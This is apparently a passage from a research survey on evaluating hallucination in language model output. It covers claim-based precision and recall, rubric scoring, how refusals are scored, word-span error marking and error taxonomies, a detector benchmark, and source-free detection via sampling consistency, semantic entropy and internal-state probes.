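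Importance to the question is also different from potential harm. Suppose someone asks when a medicine was approved, and the answer gives the right year but adds a wrong maximum dose. The dose is a side remark by VITAL's definition, but getting it wrong could injure someone. Measuring harm would require separate labels, probably from people who know the field.

### True claims that mislead together

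Scoring claims separately assumes that a text is true if each of its claims is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that this assumption often fails when several people share a name. In one example, a Llama model wrote a biography of "Dick Hanley" that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the date of death to an American football figure. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim.

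Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave five models Wikipedia passages to use in writing a biography. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group against the one Wikipedia article that fits it best. A biography of "John Hemming" that mixed three people scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. When human annotators applied both scores, D-FActScore was 8 to 16 points lower for two open models of the time.

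A summary can also mislead by changing the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner and later goes out with another man. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although every event took place.

Zheng and colleagues made 1,303 test cases from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each accurate summary into events, and a program shuffled the events to different degrees. The model then wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. The score below is roughly the chance that a method rates an accurate summary above a shuffled one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

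| Method, all with GPT-4o-mini | Average | Lightly shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| One judgement of the whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to account for the order of events. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and multiplies the share of correct events by an order score. The order score is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Four events form six pairs, so two wrong pairs give an order score of 0.67. DoveScore does much better than FActScore, but only one point better than asking the same model about the whole summary, and slightly worse than that when the events are only lightly shuffled. Dividing the text removes the order information a verifier needs to catch these errors, and adding an order score barely makes up for the loss.

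### Comparing an answer with what it should contain

Checking the claims in an answer can't show what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision and describes her exclusion from the line of succession, but omits how she returned to it and became queen.

Measuring omissions requires a list of facts that a full answer should contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of listed facts covered by at least one claim in the answer. Suppose the list for Orvand has eight facts and the chatbot's answer covers five. Recall is 0.63, and its harmonic mean with precision is 0.68. The six trivial truths cover nothing on the list, so they raise precision but not recall, and the score rises only to 0.72. Under F1@K with *K* = 10, they raised it from 0.67 to 0.92.

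The difficulty is obtaining the list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete one infeasible for open-ended text and uses *K* instead. Others have made lists anyway. *VeriFact* (2025) comes with reference facts for 1,096 prompts, and Jafari and colleagues generate theirs automatically:

1. A program retrieves documents about the question, and a model extracts facts from them with VeriScore's method.
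2. The program groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group.
3. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get the fact's importance.
4. A model decides whether the answer states or clearly implies each fact. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts.

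Jafari and colleagues conclude that the six models they tested are much better at precision than at recall. That holds for one of their three sets of prompts, where GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On another set, which covers 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

The biography results suggest that the retrieved evidence was thin. All six models had a precision between 6% and 14%, whereas human annotators in 2023 found a precision of 58% for ChatGPT on the same 183 people. The documents yielded only about 11 reference facts per person. If a fact is missing from the documents, stating it correctly lowers a model's precision, and omitting it doesn't lower recall.

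### Rubrics with more than one kind of requirement

A list of required facts also suits some questions badly. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, address this with GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question and drafted a rubric, which people then revised. A rubric can contain five kinds of item:

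- a single fact
- a list in which every item is necessary
- a list from which the answer needs only some items
- a process whose steps have a fixed order
- a relationship between things

Fixed rules turn the items into about 15 simple checks per question. A process gets one check for each step and another for the order. A list of seven dishes might become "mention at least two of the following", plus a less important check for each dish. For 98% of the questions, the rubric needed something other than single facts.

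A judge model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *m*, *p*, *o* and *c* are the numbers of checks with each mark, the score is

(*m* + 0.5*p* − 2*c*) ÷ (*m* + *p* + *o* + 2*c*)

The program calculates this separately for critical, valuable and background content, and combines the three results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Suppose six critical checks apply to the Orvand biography, and the answer meets the five that don't concern the year of birth. Leaving the year out gives a score of 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, while a wrong year gives 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. To maximize its expected score, the model should state a year only if that year has at least a 71% chance of being right, about twice the chance that F1@K required.

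Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 14 models, 58.7%. It met 55% of the checks, missed 29% and contradicted 4%, so omissions were far more common than errors. Some omissions came from not recognising the object in the photograph, since its score rose to 73.7% when the question named the object. The penalty for contradictions accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5.4, which scored 42.6%, and the open model Qwen3-VL 235B, which scored 33.0%. Each met about 39% of the checks, but Qwen3-VL contradicted almost twice as many as GPT-5.4.

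Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the 14 models identically, with scores less than two points apart. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics, and Gemini models took the top two places. The judges' agreement can't rule out that the rubrics favour facts Gemini models tend to mention, although the human revision should have reduced any such bias. GAMUT doesn't penalise false statements about anything outside the rubric, so it can't replace a measure of claim-by-claim precision.

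### Scoring refusals

A refusal makes no claims about the subject, so each scoring method needs a rule for it:

| Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Leave refusals out | Declining difficult prompts raises the score |
| Give them 0, the lowest possible score | A guess never scores worse than a refusal |
| Give them 0 and errors a negative score | Declining pays when the model is probably wrong |
| Report them separately | The score no longer gives a single ranking |

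FActScore leaves refusals out, whereas F1@K scores them 0, which can lower the average sharply. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to decline when it was likely to be wrong lowered its average F1@K from 65.6% to 30.2%. The drop doesn't show whether the refusals were sensible, because a refusal scores 0 whether it prevents ten false claims or withholds ten true ones.

Negative scores for errors can separate these cases. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns none and a wrong answer loses three. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether 12 open models follow such a rule when the prompt states it. With a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored lower than if they had declined every question, so the penalty can expose overconfidence. Stating it in the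 prompt did not make these models more careful, however. When the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, they declined less often, by 5.5 percentage points.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. In a test run, one system clearly refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also refused 18 of the 90 answerable ones. Another clearly refused none of the ten and mostly hedged. The second system looks suitably cautious if hedges count as refusals, but overconfident if they count as answers. The judge model's refusal labels matched human labels in only 45 of 80 cases.

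*AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar problem in tasks that an AI agent should decline. Some agents did nothing harmful but never told the user they had stopped. Giving these cases half credit instead of none hardly changed the ranking of 17 models (rank correlation 0.96). Giving them full credit lowered the correlation to 0.81 and raised one model's score by 24 points.

In a long answer, a model may also decline to give just one detail, for example by writing "I don't know when Orvand was born." VeriScore would probably extract no claims from that sentence, so including it would score the same as leaving it out. FActScore can even penalise such a sentence. One of the unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined was PerplexityAI's remark that little information was available about the person in question.

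## Can errors be marked word by word and sorted by type?

In span marking, an annotator or a program highlights the words in the answer that the evidence does not support, without first listing the answer's claims. Some schemes also label each highlight with an error type, such as a wrong name or an invented event.

### From highlights to a score

In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. The supplied passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for 3D ultrasounds, but gives weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Annotators highlighted eleven words of the answer, from "between" to "pictures". Marking only the two numbers, or only "best", would also have been reasonable.

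To score a detector, researchers usually compare its highlights with a human's, word by word. Each word gets one label for the human's highlights and one for the detector's, with 1 meaning a highlight overlaps the word and 0 meaning none does. Researchers then calculate precision, recall and F1 as they do for claims, but count marked words instead.

In the example sentence "She was born in Bergen in 1961 and trained under Marta Dahl", only the year is wrong. Annotator A marks "1961". Annotator B marks "born in Bergen in 1961", because the whole statement is false. If A's marks are the prediction and B's are the reference, precision is 1 ÷ 1, or 1, and recall is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.33, although both annotators found the same error. A detector that marked all twelve words of the sentence would get a higher F1 against B's marks, 0.59.

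Other measures give the same pair of annotators very different scores:

| Measure | What counts | A scored against B | B scored against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Spans with identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Word F1 | Words that both marked | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Intersection over union | Words both marked ÷ words either marked | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Span Coverage F1 | Predicted spans that lie inside a reference span | 1 | 0 |

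Belikova and Rykov propose the last measure for cases where a detector marks only part of a reference span. In their test, however, marking a single character in each reference span earned a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the text in those spans. They therefore recommend reporting it together with a measure of overlap.

Annotators often disagree about where a hallucinated span begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov studied the 154 English test answers from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages. About eleven people marked each answer, and Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator against the majority of the others. F1 was 0.65 when they compared characters and 0.29 when they required identical spans. When two people marked different text, one person's marks lay inside the other's 22% of the time. Longer spans leave more room for this kind of disagreement,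 and in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, only 8% of the 2,419 marked spans are single words.

Mu-SHROOM keeps some of this disagreement in its labels. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that text gets a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a "soft" label if at least one did. If a third person marks "in 1961" in the Orvand sentence, the hard label covers "in 1961". The soft labels record that all three people marked the year, two marked the "in" before it and one marked "born in Bergen". The organisers score detectors by intersection over union on the hard labels, and by the correlation between the detector's probabilities and the annotators' on the soft labels.

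Annotators can also disagree about whether an output is a hallucination at all, not just about where a hallucination starts and ends. In the 2024 edition of the competition, five people judged each output as a whole, and *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) reports that they often disagreed.

Answers without errors need a separate rule because there are no errors to overlap. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets the score to 1 when neither the human nor the detector marks anything. Under this rule, one wrongly marked word in a correct answer lowers the score from 1 to 0.

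### Sorting errors by type

Knowing an error's type can help an editor decide what to do about it. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six types and illustrates them with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi. The shares in the table are for answers by Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model.

| Type | Example | Share of errors |
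|---|---|---|
| Entity | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 (it was 24 June) | 55.7% |
| Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired Messi) | 2.8% |
| Sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina | 19.9% |
| Invented | Messi is famous for the "airplane kick" | 9.5% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | Messi likes singing to his family | 6.3% |

An editor can often fix an entity or relation error by changing a few words, but usually has to delete errors of the other types. "Invented" means the evidence shows the thing does not exist, whereas "unverifiable" means no evidence settles the matter.

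Akbar, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *HalluMeasure*, assign types to claims instead of spans. Their program compares each claim with a source text and decides whether the text supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. It then sorts the claims without full support into ten subtypes. These examples paraphrase theirs:

| Subtype | Source text | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Drone deliveries will begin in early 2014 | They will begin in 2013 |
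| Entity | Martin Jetpack is a New Zealand company | It is based in Sydney |
| False concatenation | The company will go public within months, and its product will come out next year | The product will come out within months |
| Attribution failure | Cooper thinks drones are under-regulated | Drones are under-regulated |
| Overgeneralisation | The product is for students of science and mathematics | It develops mathematical skills |
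| Reasoning error | The Atlas V rocket has a Russian engine | Atlas V is a Russian rocket |
| Hyperbole | The technology will significantly improve driver safety | It will revolutionise driver safety |
| Temporal | The company will use drones | The company uses drones |
| Context-based meaning | Users can turn their robot vacuum into a DJ | DJs can give the robot instructions |
| Other | (no mention of the army unveiling a robot) | The army has unveiled the Atlas robot |

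The broadest distinction, between contradicting the evidence and adding to it, applies in any field. Belikova and Rykov found it under different names in many collections, although the categories rarely match exactly. Wrong names, numbers and relations can also occur in any text that states facts.

Other error types apply only to particular kinds of text. Mishra and colleagues exclude errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic, and *FG-PRM* (2024) has a separate set of types for the steps of a mathematical solution. *HalluTruthQA-4K* has a type for attributing a statement to a scholar or text that doesn't support it. A single list for all subjects therefore has to use broad types or put many errors under "other". Even in HalluMeasure's test, which used only technology news, 48 of the 87 unsupported claims were "other".

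People do not assign the finer types very reliably. Two annotators for Mishra and colleagues agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% of the time on its exact type. Akbar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.45 for their subtypes and acknowledge that some overlap. For example, the claim about the product's release date could be a false concatenation or a temporal error.

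Programs also have trouble sorting errors by type. HalluMeasure's average F1 over the ten subtypes was 0.33, though the nine named subtypes had only 39 examples in total. FAVA, the detector that Mishra and colleagues trained, had an F1 of 0.17 for invented content in one model's answers and 0.52 in another's. For subjective statements, its F1 on the same two models was 0.71 and 0.31, respectively.

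Agreement is much higher for planted errors. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error into each correct text and asked native speakers to classify it as an entity, relation or sentence error. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. But the annotators saw the original text beside the altered one, which showed them exactly what had changed. Someone checking a real answer has no correct version to compare it with, and the answer may contain several connected errors. The two studies' labels also aren't interchangeable. A "sentence" error in Halluverse-M3 is an added statement with no counterpart in the original, while for Mishra and colleagues it is an entire statement that the evidence contradicts.

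### Marks made by people and by GPT-4o

A detector needs many marked examples to learn from. RAGTruth has 17,790 answers by six models from 2023. The models answered questions from supplied passages, described businesses from data records and summarised news. Two people marked each answer, and a third reviewed the larger disagreements. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers and 78.8% on spans.

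Niu and colleagues separate conflicts with the source from unsupported additions and label each one evident or subtle. They also flag additions that may be true, such as a local officer's name that the source doesn't mention. Researchers studying factuality can set these additions aside, while those studying groundedness can keep them.

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, replaced the annotators with GPT-4o to make PsiloQA, a collection in 14 languages:

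1. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages.
2. Twenty-four models answered the questions without seeing the passages.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and marked the words that disagreed with them.
4. Filters removed refusals, subjective questions and questions that made no sense without the passage.

This produced 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples. The marking cost about $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human marking of the roughly 6,000 answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part cost about $3,000.

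Three people then marked 100 of the English answers. Their marks overlapped with one another's by 0.77 on average (measured as intersection over union), and their combined marks overlapped with GPT-4o's by 0.71. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people nearly as much as they agreed with each other. The task was fairly easy, though, because the correct answer was available. On Mu-SHROOM's English answers, an annotator's overlap with the majority of the others was only 0.56.

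### Seven detectors on six tasks

SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, tests whether detectors trained on such collections work on other data. Huang and Lane combined nine test sets from six human-marked collections, including RAGTruth, Mu-SHROOM and the answers Mishra and colleagues collected. The 6,461 outputs cover six tasks. GPT-5 retrieved evidence for the collections that came without it.

Two of the seven detectors, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge only whole sentences. The other five mark words:

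- The RAGTruth detector is a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on RAGTruth to write out the unsupported spans.
- LettuceDetect is a smaller model trained on the same data to label each word.
- The PsiloQA detector also labels words and learned from the English part of PsiloQA.
- FAVA learned from Wikipedia-based texts in which models had planted errors.
- GPT-5-mini received written instructions and no special training.

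The table shows their F1 at the word level.

| Detector | Average | Open questions | Questions about a passage | Descriptions from data | Biographies | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.498 | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 |
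| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 |

The RAGTruth detector's first place depends on data similar to what it was trained on. Its two best tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth answers, and a quarter of the summaries also come from RAGTruth. On the three tasks without RAGTruth data, it averages 0.37, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's scores also vary least between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 versus 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector.

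Changing the collection causes the drop even when the task stays the same. The RAGTruth detector scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries but 0.323 and 0.357 on the other two sets of summaries. GPT-5-mini scored 0.541, 0.387 and 0.514 on the same three sets.

Huang and Lane trace much of this to how often errors occurred in the training data. RAGTruth's training summaries contain few hallucinated words, so the detector trained on them marks too little when errors are frequent. The PsiloQA detector did well on Mu-SHROOM, at 0.556, but marked far too much in RAGTruth's mostly correct answers, because 96% of the detector's training examples contained a hallucination.

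The scoring probably enlarges these differences. Huang and Lane appear to average F1 over answers, giving a correct answer 1 if the detector leaves it unmarked and 0 otherwise. In RAGTruth as a whole, 71% of the answers to questions about a passage contain no hallucination. If the test answers are similar, a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.71 on this task, more than GPT-5-mini's 0.603. So a high score on this task may come more from leaving correct answers unmarked than from finding the wrong words. Niu and colleagues instead measured overlap in characters, and their version of the trained detector scored only 0.58 on this task and 0.39 on summaries.

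FAVA scored only 0.235 on the answers that its own developers had collected, but all five detectors found those answers hard, and the best score was 0.327. The answers are real model output marked by students, although Belikova and Rykov list them as synthetic. Planted errors appear only in FAVA's training data, and this difference may be one reason it did poorly.

Prompted models scored much higher when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 0.425 to 0.498, and the average for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, rose from 0.298 to 0.442. Automatically tuning GPT-5-mini's instructions on a few examples raised its scores on some tasks and lowered them on others, leaving its average at 0.497.

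### How many of the misses are real?

A detector can get a low F1 score by misplacing the boundaries of errors it finds, as well as by missing errors. GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans (75%), but many of its boundaries were far from the human ones. On average, its spans were 23 words longer than the human ones when they were too long, and 31 words shorter when they were too short.

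Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to explain why GPT-5-mini had completely missed 2,524 spans. It attributed 64% of the misses to faulty human labels, including labels on spans that the source did support and on stray fragments of text. It classed most of the rest as overgeneralisations (14%), unsupported details (11%) and misattributions (7%).

If GPT-5.4's judgments are correct, about 1,600 of the human-marked spans, or 16%, are faulty. This figure is uncertain because no person checked the explanations, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the detector, so it may accept detector mistakes that it would also make. GPT-5.4 also reviewed only the spans that the detector missed, so the share of faulty labels among the rest is unknown.

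GPT-5-mini had a word-level F1 of 0.64 on Mu-SHROOM's English answers, and a single annotator had a character-level F1 of 0.65 against the majority. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5-mini matches the annotators about as well as they match one another. A detector that scored much higher on this set would mostly have learned where these annotators prefer to start and end the spans they mark.

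SHAM-Bench is also less representative of current models than its date suggests, because about 38% of its outputs come from a 2021 collection of summaries and translations, many of them produced by systems older than today's large language models.

### Errors that no highlight fits

Some errors have no particular words to mark. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) describes a medical answer that reverses a study's conclusion by stating that the design of one part of a knee implant is decisive and that another part has no significant effect. No single word is wrong, and annotators disagree about which clause to mark.

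Three language models marked spans in 40 such medical hallucinations and agreed closely, with an average F1 of 0.87. A human expert then reviewed 18 of the spans and accepted only one fully and another partly. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that their marks are right. The result casts some doubt on using machine-made marks for medical text, even though GPT-4o's marks were good on PsiloQA's short factual answers.

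Omissions are as hard to mark as they are to catch by checking claims, because there are no words to highlight. *HAD* (2025) includes the omission of key details in one of its error types, so a program can still classify the error.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* proposes writing a sentence to describe each error. In one example, a summary calls a product's sales a record, while the source says only that they passed 250,000 units. A description can explain this error, or a reversed conclusion, without anyone having to decide where the error starts and ends. Unlike a highlight, it can also show an editor why the words are wrong.

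Scoring then becomes the difficult part, because someone has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error. One might be "The answer gives the wrong year of birth" and the other "Orvand was born in 1963, not 1961". If a model decides, its mistakes affect the score. Matching is harder when a description covers two errors, or half of one.

### When to use spans and when to use claims

Marking spans is the better choice when the evidence is already available and someone wants to correct the text. A span detector doesn't rewrite the text, so it can't add a claim that isn't there or attach a pronoun to the wrong person. It can also mark a whole answer in one pass, whereas VeriScore needs about 60 steps.

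For open questions, checking whole claims works better than highlighting individual words. A program can search the web for "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911", but searching for the highlighted word "Medicine" alone wouldn't help. The share of false claims is also usually easier to interpret when comparing models, because the share of highlighted words depends on how long each highlight is.

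Mishra and colleagues tested how well the two approaches identified sentences with errors in ChatGPT's answers. FAVA had an F1 of 0.80 and FActScore 0.68. But when Huang and Lane tested FAVA on sentences from the same collection, with different evidence and their own scoring, it reached only 0.39. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that marking spans is more accurate.

A project can also use both. For HalluEntity, one of the collections in SHAM-Bench, researchers checked claims from biographies against Wikipedia, then linked the verdicts to the names and phrases in the text. An editor can then see which statement is false and which words to change, but a mistake in either step can mark the wrong words.

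## Can hallucination be measured without consulting any source?

A program that searches for evidence on each claim, or marks spans against a supplied passage, needs a text to compare the answer with. Other methods use only the model, either by comparing its answers to the same question asked several times or by using the numbers it computes while writing. These methods measure how uncertain or inconsistent a model is, so they can miss errors it makes consistently. They seem the most domain-agnostic because nobody has to choose an encyclopedia or a medical corpus.

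### Asking the same question again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned whenever someone asks, while an invented detail will change from one answer to the next. Their program works as follows:

1. The model under test writes an answer.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random.
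3. Another model compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the 20 samples. It records 0 if the sample supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear.
4. The average of the 20 numbers is the sentence's hallucination score.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 biographies by GPT-3, in which people had labelled 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences were partly or wholly false. The area under the precision-recall curve, which in effect averages precision over all thresholds, measured how well the scores ranked false sentences above true ones. A perfect ranking gets 100, and a random one gets about 73, the percentage of false sentences. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities got 87.5.

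The checking model still did better with a source. Its scores for whole biographies had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores when it was given the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, compared with 0.78 when it was given the samples.

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, applied the idea to single facts, written as triplets like RefChecker's. In its simplest form, the hallucination score of a fact *f* is

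*H*(*f*) = 1 − (samples that contain *f*) ÷ (all samples)

In another version, a language model reads each sample and judges whether it supports the fact. On 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 biographies, this version scored 93.4. Giving each fact the SelfCheckGPT score of its sentence achieved 86.2, and guessing achieved 65.8.

The finer scores also helped with corrections. When GPT-4o revised the biographies without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. However, Sawczyn and colleagues chose the thresholds for "suspect" using labels from the same biographies, so the gain might be smaller on new text.

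SelfCheckGPT did much worse outside biographies. Its score fell from 93.6 on biographies (in Sawczyn and colleagues' rerun) to 46.9 on answers about mixed topics. Part of the drop is due to a lower baseline, since only 22% of the mixed-topic sentences were false and guessing scored 22 instead of 73. But SelfCheckGPT also closed only a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect ranking on mixed topics, compared with about three quarters on biographies.

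### Ten answers in three groups

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes it as a way to detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the model makes something up. It uses the formula that DecMetrics applies to clusters of claims, but it groups whole answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "in 1961" and "She was born in 1961" count as one answer.

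Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times when Lena Orvand was born. Seven answers give 1961, two give 1963 and one gives 1958. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so with natural logarithms the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy would be 0 for ten identical answers and 2.30 for ten different ones. It also depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the program wrongly split the seven answers into groups of four and three because of their wording, entropy would rise to 1.28.

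The correct year in this example is 1963. Entropy describes the whole set of answers and doesn't identify the right one. FactSelfCheck's formula does give each year its own score, but here the scores are misleading:

| Year | Samples | Hallucination score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 7 | 0.3 | No |
| 1963 | 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 1958 | 1 | 0.9 | No |

### Scoring every claim in a long answer

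No two biographies of Orvand will have quite the same meaning, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would be useless. Researchers therefore divide the answer into claims and score each one, mostly in one of two ways. The first compares the claim with complete new answers. The basic score in *IUQ* (2026) is the share of sampled answers that imply the claim. The second has a model write a question that the claim answers, such as "When was Lena Orvand born?", then measures how much the answers to that question vary. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tests a version that averages the results from five questions per claim.

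*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan et al., 2026) compared these methods on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For the first method, each model answered every prompt ten more times. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mostly agreed with a sample of its labels (kappa 0.78 to 0.84).

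The table shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores better than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with new answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Link claims and answers in a graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Ask a question about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ask the model for its confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

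The simplest comparison did about as well as the more elaborate graph, and it needs relatively few model calls. For an answer with 25 claims, it needs 11 extra calls, ten for the samples and one to extract the claims, while asking one question per claim needs about 175. Using more than five samples hardly improved the results. Even so, *MUCH* (2025) argues that the need for several answers to every prompt limits the adoption of such methods.

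Even with the best result, 0.80, one in five pairs of a true and a false claim is in the wrong order. The figures for science and geography may also be inflated, because Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles.

### Reading the model's internal states

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden or internal states, for each word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy without sampling further answers.

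Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them:

1. Models wrote long answers to thousands of prompts about people, court cases, research and other topics.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date or similar detail and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two both counted as hallucinated.
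3. The probe learned a weight for each number in the internal state **h** of a word fragment. It adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability, *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. The highest probability among a detail's fragments is the score of the whole detail. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so an average would hide the error.

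A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, which can slightly change what the model writes. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Recall is measured at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 10% of the supported details.

| Detector | AUROC, general questions | Recall | AUROC, medical questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
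| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Suppose an answer contains 100 such details, ten of them invented. The strongest probe would catch about seven of the ten and wrongly flag nine others. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. They also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, but found that meaningfully reducing wrong answers this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

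These probes need no source when they run, but their training labels came from web searches. The labels were imperfect, and a person agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test, Claude found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. The probes can also miss errors in which every name is real, such as a false claim that Marta Dahl trained under Lena Orvand.

Training on labelled errors helps other kinds of detector too. Rykov and colleagues found that small models trained to mark hallucinated spans outperformed uncertainty-based methods on PsiloQA's test set, which covers 14 languages.

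### Errors that a model repeats

If all ten samples had given 1961, entropy would be 0 and the wrong year would look safe. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such a mistake a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. They tested detectors on four models with short trivia and science questions, using separate sets for self-consistent and inconsistent errors.

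| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree. The probe also did worse on these errors, and that result is more informative because the probe doesn't use samples.

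A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure comes from a single pair of models, and models trained on the same widespread misconception could still agree on it.

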